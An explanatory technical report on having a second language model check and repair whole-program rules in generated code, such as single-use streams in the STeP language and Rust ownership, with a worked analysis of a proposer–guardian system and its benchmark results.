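# Using a Second Language Model to Check and Correct Whole-Program Constraints

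## Global constraints and the two-model arrangement

Language models write a program from the first line to the last, which makes some rules awkward to follow. For example, a rule may allow a certain value to be used only once in the whole program, so whether a line breaks the rule depends on the rest of the program. One remedy is to give the finished draft to a second language model, which looks for violations and repairs those it finds. This is easy to set up, but its usefulness depends on how reliable the second model is and on whether an ordinary program, such as a compiler, could have made the same check.

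### How a language model writes a program

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are fragments such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a prompt and the text it has written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative Compilation* that this procedure can produce any string, so it does not guarantee a valid program in the intended language.

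A model becomes an agent when the surrounding software gives it a job and, usually, some means of acting. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that plan trips and shopping, uses the word in this usual sense. The agent receives a request and calls tools such as a product search, reading each result before deciding on the next call. It can make up to 400 calls per task before it returns a plan. *Adaptive Self-improvement LLM Agentic System for ML Library Development* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more loosely. Each of its agents is a single model with its own standing prompt, which contains a task description, background knowledge and a few worked examples. Two models that check each other's work need to be agents only in this looser sense.

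### Local properties and global constraints

A constraint is local if a reader can check it by looking at one item at a time, and global if whether it is met depends on the whole. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (2025), another planning benchmark, makes the same distinction. It treats the type of hotel room as a local constraint and the budget as a global one, because the budget restricts the entire itinerary.

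Suppose a shopper has 100 euros and fills a basket with a coat for 45, shoes for 35 and a bag for 25. Each item has the right size and colour and costs far less than 100 euros, but the basket costs 105. The shopper could get within budget by dropping any one item or swapping it for something five euros cheaper, so no single item is at fault. The shopper would like some of these repairs much better than others. Picking the cheapest item at each step doesn't always help, because DeepPlanning includes coupons, and with a coupon a more expensive item can lower the final total.

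On that benchmark, a model can score well on individual requirements while most of its plans still contain an error. On the travel tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort reached a composite score of 85.8 out of 100 for meeting the requirements, but only 35.0% of its plans were fully correct. On the leaderboard that accompanies Qwen's *DeepPlanning*, updated in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus had a slightly lower composite score of 83.2, but 61.5% of its plans were fully correct. The gap therefore varies between models. The figures also mix two causes of failure, because a plan counts as incorrect whether it misses one personal request or exceeds the budget.

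In a program, the items are lines of code, and the equivalent of the total may be a count, an order of events, or a match between distant parts.

### The main kinds of global constraint in programs

The simplest global constraints concern how many times a program uses a value. An affine type constraint allows at most one use, and a linear constraint requires exactly one. If line 3 passes the value `s` to one function and line 90 passes it to another, the program breaks both rules, though either line would be fine without the other. A program that never uses `s` satisfies the affine rule but breaks the linear one. Zhang and colleagues work with STeP (Streaming Tensor Programs), a language for a class of AI chips. Data in STeP travels in streams, which behave like queues, so at most one operation can consume each stream. They call this affine rule a global property because it depends on how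 many times the whole program uses a variable.

The programming language Rust applies related rules to every program. According to *What Is Ownership?*, a chapter of the language's manual, each value has exactly one owner at a time, and the program discards the value when execution leaves the owner's scope, the part of the code where that variable is valid. After `let b = a;`, where `a` holds a piece of text, `b` owns the text and any later use of `a` is an error. Code can also borrow a value through a reference without taking ownership. *References and Borrowing* states that at any moment a value may have either one reference that can change it or any number that can only read it.

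Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues show a model breaking Rust's borrowing rule. The task was to strip a header from a message. The model's code first took a reference to the header, then deleted the header from the message, and on the next line read the header through the old reference. Taking the reference and deleting the header are each legal, and they conflict only because a later line still uses the reference. One repair is to copy the header before deleting it.

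In languages that leave memory to the programmer, a program must request a block of memory before using it and release it afterwards. Each allocation must be paired with exactly one release, according to the Rust manual. Failing to release a block wastes memory, releasing it too early leaves an invalid variable, and releasing it twice can corrupt memory and open a security hole. In a typical case, a function allocates a block at the top and frees it at the bottom, but returns early when an input is missing and so never releases the block.

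Hardware sets budgets too. A graphics processor (GPU) runs a small program, called a kernel, on many threads at once, and it groups the threads into blocks. NVIDIA's *Compute Capabilities* lists the limits for its current chips, including 1,024 threads per block, 255 registers (the fastest kind of storage) per thread and 65,536 registers per block. A kernel that uses 100 registers per thread and 1,024 threads per block meets the first two limits but exceeds the third, because it needs 102,400 registers per block. The buffers that a block keeps in shared memory, which all its threads can use, must also fit within a total, which is 227 KB on the B200 chip according to NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture*. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), which collects questions for coding agents that tune kernels, includes one about the register budget of each group of threads and whether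 the sum fits.

Exceeding a hardware budget is different from using the hardware inefficiently. In *OptiML* (2026), a system in which a model writes and tunes GPU code, some of the model's changes request so much shared memory that the code fails to compile, while others compile but run much more slowly. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (2026) counts a resource decision as a resource fault only if it makes execution invalid or incomplete. The study found only six such faults, 2% of the issues it examined.

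The last kind of constraint is agreement between functions or files. If one function returns a time in seconds and code in another file reads it as milliseconds, each is correct on its own, but the program is wrong. *CuTeGen* (2026), another system for model-written GPU code, includes a warning about a subtler case in its prompt. A kernel stores a matrix in shared memory in one orientation, and several later steps read it. According to the prompt, the most common bug in one family of kernels is a fix that changes only the matrix's declaration or only the order in which the code fills it. The fix works only if every later step also uses the new orientation.

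### Judging a draft and repairing it

In the two-model arrangement, a generator writes the draft and a checker reads it. The checker starts with the complete text, so it can compare line 3 with line 90 before it answers. The generator and checker may be the same model with different prompts.

A checker can have two parts. The gate determines whether a draft program needs correction and may give a reason. The corrector rewrites drafts that the gate finds faulty. Some checkers have only a gate and send faulty drafts back to the generator. Others combine the two, as in the system of Zhang and colleagues, where a "proposer" writes the code and a "guardian" both checks and repairs it.

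The gate and the corrector fail in different ways. For example, the gate can correctly detect that a program uses a stream twice, and the corrector can then delete the second use. The program then satisfies the affine rule but computes the wrong result. In the table, a sound draft has no faults.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Sound draft | Correct verdict | False alarm; a rewrite may then make the draft faulty (corruption) |
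| Faulty draft | Missed violation | Correct verdict, though the repair may still fail |

A false alarm does not always corrupt the draft, since the corrector may return it unchanged or rewrite it harmlessly. The missed-violation rate is the share of faulty drafts that the checker passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound drafts that it flags. A single accuracy figure can therefore hide a poor score on whichever group is smaller.

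*Towards security defect prediction with AI* (2018) calls an analysis sound if it never accepts an incorrect program, which means it misses no violations, and complete if it always accepts a correct one, which means it raises no false alarms. An error-free checker needs both properties, since a checker can be sound just by rejecting every program or complete just by accepting every program.

Some authors use "sound" in the opposite sense from this report. According to the abstract of a 2016 talk at SPLASH, a programming conference, a sound static analysis (one that examines code without running it) catches all bugs, whereas a sound dynamic analysis (one that observes the program as it runs) warns only of true bugs. Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, reconciles the two uses by defining soundness as "analysis claim implies truth". Soundness then rules out missed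 violations when the claim is that a program is free of errors, and false alarms when the claim is that it has a bug. This report treats acceptance as the claim, which is natural for a checker that passes or rejects drafts, and Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues do the same.

### Counting successes: pass@1 and pass@n

Because a model draws its tokens at random, the same prompt can yield a correct program on one run and a faulty one on the next. Researchers therefore take several samples for each task. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard way to estimate it. For T tasks, with n samples for each and $c_i$ correct samples for task i,

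$$q_i = \binom{n-c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_T}{T}.$$

The binomial coefficient before the slash counts the ways to pick k of the n samples and get only failures, and the one after it counts all the ways to pick k samples. Their ratio $q_i$ is the chance that a random pick for task i contains only failures, so $1-q_i$ is the chance that it contains at least one success. Pass@k is the average of $1-q_i$ over the tasks.

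The two most important settings of k are 1 and n. With k = 1, $1-q_i$ reduces to $c_i/n$, so pass@1 is the average success rate of a single sample. With k = n, the pick includes every sample, so $1-q_i$ is 1 if the task has any correct sample and 0 otherwise, and pass@n is the share of tasks that the system solved at least once. For example, suppose three tasks have four samples each, of which four, one and none are correct. Then pass@1 is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or about 0.42, and pass@4 is 2/3. Half of the possible pairs for the second task include its one correct sample, so pass@2 is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.5.

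Chen and colleagues show that replacing the binomials with $1-(1-p)^k$, where p is the task's observed success rate, gives a biased estimate that is too low on average for k above 1. For the second task, it gives 0.44 instead of 0.5 at k = 2. They drew 200 samples per task to keep the binomial estimate steady.

A high pass@k is useful only if the correct sample can be identified. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples when an oracle that already knows the tests picks the sample. Their 2021 model solved 37.7% of 164 small Python problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among them, but only 44.5% when the sample with the highest average probability under the model was chosen. A second model that judged drafts well could recover some of that difference.

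A bad corrector also affects the two measures differently. If it spoils one of the four correct samples for the first task in the example, pass@1 falls but pass@4 does not change. A study that reports only pass@n can therefore completely miss that the corrector is breaking correct programs.

### Rules with an exact checker and rules without one

An exact checker is a conventional program, such as a compiler or static analyser, that uses a fixed procedure to decide whether code follows a rule. Exact checkers can already check some global constraints. A short program can count the uses of a variable, and Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs with a standard Python module that turns program text into a tree. The Rust compiler enforces ownership and borrowing. Once a compiler has assigned the registers, checking a register budget takes only arithmetic.

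Other rules cannot be checked perfectly, and lecture slides from the University of Maryland give "Is this pointer used after its memory is freed?" as an example. The reason is that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program eventually stops (the halting problem). Given any program P that does not itself misuse memory, we can build a new program that frees a block, runs P, and then reads the block. The new program reads freed memory exactly when P stops. A perfect checker for this rule could therefore decide whether P stops, which is impossible. Real tools for such rules raise false alarms, miss errors, or both.

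Language designers often replace the rule they care about with a stricter one that a compiler can decide. Rust's borrowing rule does this for memory safety, but it also rejects some programs that would never misbehave, such as certain programs that hold changeable references to two different elements of the same list. The compiler is then exact for the stricter rule and incomplete for the original aim. Incompleteness also causes problems for users beyond these rejections. *Completeness in static analysis by abstract interpretation, a personal point of view* (2022) observes that some incomplete methods succeed or fail on seemingly trivial details, and that giving the tool more precise information about a program's inputs can stop it from proving something it could prove before.

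A compiler can check some kinds of agreement between parts of a program but not others. It can confirm that two functions exchange a number, but if the types record no units, it cannot detect that one of them means seconds. A checker for that rule has to infer what the code is for, perhaps from names and comments, and a language model has an advantage over a fixed procedure there. It has no such advantage in counting the uses of a stream. For that rule, the second model is useful only if it repairs the draft, since the exact checker can only report the violation. The halting argument applies to language models as much as to compilers, so no second model can be perfect on the undecidable rules either, but it can be right more often than the alternatives on the programs that people want.

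## Why step-by-step generation breaks whole-program rules

Researchers often blame violations of whole-program rules on the way language models generate text. In *AdaTrans*, which presents a system for translating C programs into Rust, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a model has a "myopic bias" because it predicts each token from local context. They say its code therefore reads well line by line but breaks Rust's ownership and borrowing rules. They state this as background and do not test it.

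Each prediction draws on all the text so far, so calling it "local" is misleading. A program of ordinary length fits easily into that input, so line 3 is still available when the model writes line 90, but the text that comes after the current token is not.

A model could break a whole-program rule for at least three reasons. It may have to commit to a choice before it has written the later code that the choice depends on. The rule may be so hard that any method would struggle with it. Or the model may write each part of the program well but fail to make the parts fit together. A second model helps with some of these problems much more than with others.

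### The order of writing

Suppose a program needs a stream `s` on line 3 and again on line 90, in a language that allows each stream only one use. The program must copy `s` before line 3 and give one copy to each line. A model that writes from top to bottom reaches line 3 before it has written line 90, which determines whether the copy is needed. If it leaves the copy out, the first use will be in its input when it reaches line 90, but it can't go back and add the copy. It can only break the rule or work around it, for instance by loading the data a second time.

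Liu and colleagues give a Rust example with the same structure. A program reads words in a loop and collects them in a list. The model's first line declares a list of references to text (`Vec<&str>`). Each word is stored in a variable that Rust discards after each pass through the loop, so the list would refer to text that no longer exists, and the compiler rejects the program. The fix is to change the first line so that the list owns its text (`Vec<String>`).

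This explanation doesn't fit violations where the model already has the information it needs. If a function allocates a block of memory and then returns early without freeing it, the allocation was already in the model's input when it wrote the early return, and it only had to free the block first. Similarly, if one function returns seconds and the model later writes code that reads the result as milliseconds, the first function was already in its input.

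Writing in order doesn't make any rule impossible to follow, either. The probability of a whole program with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ can always be split into a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

This holds for every distribution, including one that contains only valid programs. A model with exactly the right next-token probabilities for that distribution would never use `s` twice. But the right probability of a copy at line 3 is a sum over all possible continuations, and a model may not have learned to compute it.

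*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) tests how much the order of generation can matter. The task is to find a path through a graph in which several arms leave one start node and the goal lies on one of them. A model that writes the path from the start must choose the right arm at its first step, so it has to solve the whole problem before it writes anything. Writing backwards from the goal leaves only one possible next node at each step. Models trained to write the path forwards failed, but even models trained from scratch solved the task when the path was reversed. The graph and the answer are the same in both versions, so the order must account for the difference. However, the test covers only what a model can learn from one artificial task, and it doesn't estimate how many faulty programs result from generation order.

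Some newer models don't write from left to right. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) studies one of them, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind. The model starts with a "canvas" of random tokens and revises the whole canvas repeatedly, usually in 12 to 16 steps, so later tokens can influence earlier ones. Such a model could in principle decide where a program uses a stream before adding the copies further up, which is the order the stream problem requires. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of these models for code, argues that they suit programming better because they can lay out a program's structure first and fill in names and operations later.

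A diffusion model has this freedom only within a single canvas. The model writes longer outputs one canvas after another, and one of Engels and colleagues' experiments used four canvases of 256 tokens each. If the second use of a stream falls in a later canvas than the first, a diffusion model has no more freedom than an ordinary one.

A checker that receives the finished draft has both uses in its input before it writes anything, so it can insert the copy when its rewrite reaches line 3. But the checker usually writes token by token too, so it can repeat the generator's mistake if its rewrite adds a second use of some other stream. Its verdict may also be less accurate if it must begin with "valid" or "faulty", because it then has to do all its counting while it computes one token. If it lists every use first, it can refer back to the list when it decides.

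The generator could gain the same advantage by taking its own draft as input. The order of writing is therefore an argument for a second pass, but using a second model needs a separate justification.

### Rules that are hard for any method

Some tasks are hard no matter what order the text is written in. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves two theorems about such tasks. It treats the language model as an oracle, which an algorithm gives a string and which returns one randomly drawn next token. The algorithm must output a string that satisfies the constraint and that the model has a nonzero probability of generating, or report failure if no such string exists.

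Theorem 1 concerns the number of calls to the model. The strings consist of D bits, and the constraint is that the number of 1s must be even. The model has a hidden string $\hat{s}$ of D − 1 bits, which the algorithm does not know. It chooses each of the first D − 1 bits by a fair coin flip. The last bit is then fixed:

- If the first D − 1 bits match $\hat{s}$, the model adds the bit that makes the number of 1s even.
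- Otherwise, it adds the bit that makes the number odd.

When D = 4 and the hidden string is 101, the start 101 leads to 1010, which has two 1s and satisfies the constraint. Every other start leads to a string with an odd number of 1s; for example, 110 becomes 1101. Only one of the eight strings the model can produce is valid. Calls with shorter strings return coin flips, which give no information about the hidden string. A wrong guess of the first three bits rules out only that guess, so the algorithm has to search through $2^{D-1}$ possibilities.

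Botta and colleagues put the expected number of calls at $2^{D-1}$ or more. This seems too high by a factor of about two, because a search in random order finds the hidden string halfway through on average. The halved number still doubles with each extra bit and is about 550 billion at D = 41.

The hardness in Theorem 1 comes from the model, since the constraint is trivial. A string of zeros has an even number of 1s, but it counts as a solution only if the hidden string is also all zeros, because otherwise the model would never produce it. Someone who wants a valid program has no reason to require that the model could have produced it. The theorem also treats the model as a black box and shows only that one very awkward model exists. Botta and colleagues think the obstacle could plausibly arise in practice, because language models often behave unpredictably on rare inputs, and long strings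 are more likely to contain something rare.

A checker would not help with this task, because the algorithm can already count the 1s in a finished string. A process verifier, which judges whether a partial string can still be completed to satisfy the constraint, would give no information either, because the answer is yes for every string shorter than D bits.

In Theorem 2 the constraint itself is hard. It uses a version of the knapsack problem: given whole-number weights $X_1, \dots, X_D$ and a target c, choose some of the weights so that they add up to exactly c. A string of bits $s_1 \dots s_D$ records the choice, with 1 for each chosen weight, and the constraint is

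$$s_1X_1 + s_2X_2 + \dots + s_DX_D = c.$$

With the weights 3, 5, 8 and 11, a target of 14 requires the string 1001 (3 + 11), and a target of 13 requires 0110 (5 + 8). Changing the target by one flips every bit, including the first. The model in this theorem gives every string a positive probability, so it rules out no string. Checking a string takes only addition. But an algorithm that could always produce a valid string quickly would also solve the knapsack problem quickly, which is NP-hard and has no known method that solves every case efficiently.

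This too is a worst-case result. Many individual knapsack problems are easy, and a standard method solves them quickly when the numbers are small. The theorem also applies to every algorithm, so the difficulty isn't specific to writing one token at a time. A second model would help little where the theorem applies. Its gate could detect a wrong total by adding up the weights, but its corrector would have to solve the same knapsack problem as the generator.

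The affine rule, by contrast, is easy to check and to satisfy. Checking it only requires counting the uses of each stream. If a draft uses a stream three times, a simple procedure can make the copies before the first use and give each operation its own. Staying below a hardware budget is also easy, since a program can use smaller buffers, although making the best use of the budget may be hard. Computational hardness therefore can't explain why a model uses a stream twice.

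### Getting the parts right but not the whole

A model may also write single functions well but be bad at making them work together. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence. The researchers used Dafny, a programming language in which each function can carry a contract. The contract states what the function requires of its input and guarantees about its output, and a verifier tries to prove that the code and the contracts agree. Xu and colleagues removed the contracts from 300 verified programs, each a chain of two to five functions in which one function's output is the next one's input. They then asked 13 models to rewrite the contracts, but not to write the programs themselves.

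In one failure, a model left out the guarantee that a function called `digitSum` never returns a negative number. The function was correct, but the next function in the chain needed a non-negative input, and the verifier could not prove the input was non-negative without the guarantee. Xu and colleagues examined 900 failures and put 39% in this category, where a contract is too weak or too strong for the rest of the program. In another 22%, the contracts or other annotations contradicted the code.

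The best-known result from this work is that the share of programs verified fell from over 58% on earlier single-function benchmarks to 3.69% on the multi-function programs. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, cite this drop as evidence that success on single functions does not carry over. The 3.69% comes from the first version of Xu and colleagues' paper but doesn't match the results listed there. In those results, the 13 models average about 1.3% with eight attempts per program, and the best, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reaches 7%. In the version published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026, Xu and colleagues report that the strongest model verified 2% of the chained programs within eight attempts and that most models verified less than 1%. They also added 100 programs whose functions do not form a simple chain, which were difficult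 too.

The pass rate would fall even if combining functions added no difficulty. If each function passed independently with a probability of 0.58, about 17% of the chained programs would pass, since they have 3.2 functions on average ($0.58^{3.2} \approx 0.17$). The observed rate is much lower, which suggests a further problem in how the functions work together.

The comparison cannot isolate that problem because the functions and the task also differ. Xu and colleagues deliberately chose complex functions, from roughly the top 30% of their source. DafnyBench, one of the earlier benchmarks, removes assertions and loop invariants (statements that stay true on every pass through a loop) but leaves the contracts in place. If the harder functions each passed only 29% of the time, multiplying those rates would by itself bring the overall rate down to 2%. A better control would be to test the same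 functions separately with the same annotations removed.

These results nevertheless suggest that a checker could fail too, because having the whole program available is not enough. The models had the code of every function in their input when they wrote the first contract, much as a checker has the whole draft, and they still failed to make the contracts agree.

Li and Song tried to make the task easier by breaking it up. They asked models whether C programs were memory-safe, either giving them all the code at once or starting with the functions that call no others and working up to their callers. In the second method, the model summarises in plain language what each function allocates, frees and requires, and the summaries go into the prompt for the functions that call it. This helped on several groups of programs, especially with smaller models, but not on all of them, and it sometimes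 caused new errors. So at least part of the difficulty seems to be recovering facts about one function while reasoning about another.

Newer systems do far better on related tasks. *AxDafny* (2026), which uses feedback from the verifier, reached 92.7% on DafnyBench, so 58% is no longer a good baseline even for single functions. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can prove that parts of real Rust systems are correct. With the same agent software, success ranged from 17% to 94% depending on the model. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the 13 models that Xu and colleagues first tested, scored 17%.

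Some of these proofs need helper lemmas, intermediate results that the agent must state and prove separately. On the 460 tasks whose original proofs use them, the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 71% to 57%, but that of Claude Opus 4.5 fell only from 92% to 87%. Combining parts still lowers the success rate, but much less for the stronger model. These results count against the view, which Xu and colleagues took in the first version of their paper, that the failure is built into the architecture of current models. However, neither result measures a model writing unaided in one pass, and neither directly repeats Xu and colleagues' test.

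### Planning ahead inside the model

The order of writing matters less if a model can plan text before writing it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides such planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) already represent a later word. In backward planning, that representation influences the words leading up to the later word.

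Maar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it began writing, its activations contained a component for "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that component, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The intervention changed the earlier words as well as the rhyme, so the model was planning in both senses.

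Maar and colleagues tested for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed the activations at a single point near the end of the first line to push them towards a different rhyme. This changed both the final word of the next line and the words before it. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal among language models.

Other studies have found less planning. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with another rhyme. Gemma-3-27B then produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of completions. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but replacing the activations at the last word of the first line did change their rhymes. These two models seem to use that word directly, without first forming a plan at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent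 Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that Qwen-3 models often identify a rhyme in advance but that even the larger ones seldom plan far ahead. They did find planning over very short distances, an ability that grows with model size. For example, Qwen-3 14B writes "an" because its activations already represent "accountant".

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) also provides some direct evidence from code. It studied Gemma-2-2B, a small model, on simple Python tasks that the model could solve. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. When the model wrote the comma after the list's name, its activations already represented the `1` that it would write eight tokens later in `x[1]`. Suppressing that representation made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.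 On other tasks, and sometimes on neighbouring tokens of the same program, the model did not plan.

Eight tokens is much shorter than the gap between line 3 and line 90. The rhyming words in Ma and Rui's experiment were also about eight tokens past the line break on average. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui could predict the token eight places ahead no better from a model's activations than from word frequencies alone. That doesn't rule out less specific planning, because a model could represent that it will need `s` again without representing any particular token.

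Often the model won't need much foresight, because the request makes the second use predictable. A program that divides each number in a stream by the total must go through the stream once to find the total and again to do the division. A model that recognises this from the task description can copy the stream at the start. Writing the program in order is a bigger obstacle when the second use comes from a choice the model makes partway through.

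### Drafting before the final answer

A model can also plan in writing. Engels and colleagues note that most leading models are now reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. There, the model can draft the program, list the uses of each stream, find that the draft uses `s` twice and decide to add a copy. When it then writes the final program, the draft and the correction are already in its input, so at line 3 it has the same advantage as a checker, without a second model.

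A reasoning model can draft the code before writing the final version, but it may reason about the algorithm without drafting the code, or add a new use while writing the final version. In the first version of their paper, Xu and colleagues found no clear advantage for reasoning models. With eight attempts, DeepSeek-R1 verified 0.33% of the programs and QwQ-32B verified none. But almost every model scored close to zero, so the test could hardly have shown a difference, and much stronger reasoning models have appeared since.

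Most leading models in 2026 therefore still generate text token by token, but it is inaccurate to call their reasoning "local". They use everything they have written so far, sometimes prepare for words they have not reached, and can revise a draft before giving their answer. The argument still applies mainly to a model that writes its program without drafting it first. If the program needs a copy at line 3 and the model fails to anticipate this, it cannot go back and add one, but a second pass can. If the first model has already drafted and checked its program, a second model has to find errors that the first one missed in the same text.

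## A worked case: the proposer and the guardian

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of the two-model arrangement and presented it at ICML 2025. Their proposer writes programs in STeP, and their guardian checks each program against one global constraint, the affine rule that at most one operation may consume each stream. They added the guardian because they expected a model that writes from left to right to have difficulty with this rule. That reasoning applies fairly well here, since the models in their main experiments did not write a long chain of thought before answering.

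### Streams and the Copy primitive

STeP is a language for dataflow chips, which consist of many small compute and memory units connected by hardware queues that carry data. *Streaming Tensor Programs* (Sohn, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the full language, describes a program for such a chip as a graph. Each node is an operation, which Zhang and colleagues call a primitive, and each connection between nodes becomes a queue. The primitives run at the same time and process items as they arrive.

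Reading an item from a queue removes it, so two primitives reading from the same queue would each receive only part of the stream. STeP avoids this by letting each stream feed only one primitive. If two primitives need the same data, the program must call Copy, which turns one stream into two identical ones.

Streams also contain markers that record how the data are arranged. In the notation of Sohn and colleagues, a short stream might look like this:

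$$4,\ 7,\ S_1,\ 9,\ S_2,\ 5,\ S_2,\ D$$

The marker $S_1$ ends a row, $S_2$ ends a group of rows and $D$ ends the stream. This stream holds two groups, one with the rows (4, 7) and (9) and the other with the single row (5). Arithmetic primitives compute with the values, while shape primitives change only the markers, for example to split one long row into several short ones. Programs that needed shape primitives were much harder for the models.

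When Zhang and colleagues began, the only public description of STeP was a three-page workshop paper without code examples. No model could have seen a STeP program in training, so the proposer had to learn the language from its prompt. There was also no chip to run the programs on, so the researchers wrote a simulator in Python. *Elasticy* (2026) has since adopted STeP as the input language for a compiler and a new hardware design.

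### One draft through the system

Each task starts with a short structured description that lists the input streams, the functions that the hardware can apply to their items, and a line of PyTorch (a machine learning library) that computes the desired output. The proposer's prompt adds definitions of STeP's primitives, with examples, and some patterns for combining them. The proposer then writes only the implementation, which takes a few lines in the published examples.

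One of those examples is a small mixture-of-experts layer. Such a layer sends each item to some of several small networks, called experts, and adds up their results. Suppose the proposer writes the following draft, shown here in simplified notation:

```
S0 = Zip(X, G)
S2 = Partition(S0, N)
S3 = [Map(expert0, S2[0]), Map(expert1, S2[1])]
S4 = Merge(S3, N)
```

Zip pairs each item in `X` with the weights in `G` that set how much each expert counts. Stream `N` records which experts should receive each item. Partition uses `N` to send the items to their experts, Map applies the experts, and Merge uses `N` again to bring the results back together. The draft computes the correct result, but `N` feeds two primitives.

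The guardian then takes this draft as input. It combines the gate and the corrector in one call, so it returns a program without a separate verdict. Here it should insert `N0, N1 = Copy(N)` before the call to Partition, then pass `N0` to Partition and `N1` to Merge.

A code generator, which is an ordinary program, wraps the guardian's version in a test script. The guardian's version then undergoes two exact tests. The first runs it in the simulator on random inputs, with a single set of input sizes, and compares the output with PyTorch's. The second parses it into a syntax tree and checks that no stream feeds more than one primitive. Zhang and colleagues count a sample as correct only if it passes both tests.

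Comparing outputs alone would probably miss the fault in the draft. In the simulator code that Zhang and colleagues give for one primitive, reading a stream leaves its data in place. A program that uses `N` twice could therefore produce the right numbers in simulation and fail only on a real chip. Without the syntax-tree check, the guardian would have seemed to make little difference.

The guardian runs before the tests and never receives their results. If it misses a violation or repairs one incorrectly, the sample fails.

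### The guardian's three demonstrations

The guardian's prompt contains the rule that a program can consume each stream only once, an instruction to add copies where necessary, and three demonstrations. Each demonstration includes a draft, the desired output and a short explanation.

One demonstration has the same fault as the draft above, with stream `E1` feeding both Partition and Merge. Its answer gives each primitive its own copy of `E1`. Zhang and colleagues kept the tasks in their prompts out of the benchmark, but seven of the 26 benchmark tasks also involve running experts or building a whole mixture-of-experts layer, so the guardian may have had a close pattern to follow on some of them.

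In another demonstration, three primitives consume `E0`:

```
E1 = Map(predict, E0)
E2 = Map(router, E1)
E3 = Map(affinity, E0)
E4 = Zip(E0, E3)
return E4
```

Copy produces only two streams, so the answer uses it twice. The first Copy splits `E0` into `E0_0` and `E0_1`, and the second splits `E0_0` into `E0_2` and `E0_3`. The second Copy uses up `E0_0`, which leaves `E0_1`, `E0_2` and `E0_3` for the three primitives. In general, a stream used k times needs k − 1 Copy operations.

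This program also computes `E2` but never uses it, which the affine rule allows and a linear rule would not. Deleting the first two lines would give the same output with only one copy, but the answer keeps them. The demonstration thus shows the corrector how to make a narrow kind of repair by adding copies and leaving everything else alone, which is a sensible way to limit corruption.

The remaining demonstration contains no violation:

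```
E1 = Bufferize(E0)
E2 = Map(gate, E1)
E3 = Map(top2, E2)
return E3, E2
```

Here `E2` feeds a primitive and is also one of the program's outputs. The explanation describes every stream as consumed only once, so the rule counts uses by primitives and ignores returns. A reader who knows only that streams behave like queues might well count the return as a second use. If the guardian made that mistake and added a copy, the program would still be correct, so this false alarm would do no harm. But ignoring returns is safe only when the program isn't part of a larger one. If a larger program passed the returned `E2` to another primitive, two primitives would be reading the same stream, and checking either piece of code by itself would miss it.

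In the demonstrations, the desired output for the sound program is the whole program again, because the guardian has no short way to accept a draft. It must reproduce every line, and any slip can corrupt a sound program. The explanation also comes after the output, so a guardian that imitates this order writes its corrected program before it has listed the uses of any stream and can't use a written count to help. The demonstrations also don't state what the programs should compute, so they prepare the guardian to find reused streams but not to notice that a draft implements the wrong operation.

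### Results with and without the guardian

Zhang and colleagues compared the proposer alone with the proposer and guardian together on 26 tasks, covering eight groups of operations common in language models, such as attention, normalisation and matrix multiplication. Both agents were the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers took 64 samples per task at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is.

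The table divides the tasks by whether the reference solution needs shape primitives and whether it uses any stream more than once.

| Tasks | Number | Solved, proposer alone | Solved, with guardian | Pass@1, proposer alone | Pass@1, with guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, no reuse | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.685 | 0.663 |
| Arithmetic, reuse | 8 | 5 | 8 | 0.232 | 0.455 |
| Shape, no reuse | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0.145 | 0.167 |
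| Shape, reuse | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.004 | 0.051 |
| All | 26 | 16 | 22 | 0.296 | 0.371 |

Almost all of the gain is on tasks with reuse, which is where the guardian should help if it works. On these 12 tasks, the number solved rose from 6 to 11 and pass@1 rose from 0.156 to 0.320. About 246 of 768 samples were correct with the guardian, compared with about 120 without it. This difference is more than seven times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On the 14 tasks without reuse, overall pass@1 was 0.415 both with and without the guardian.

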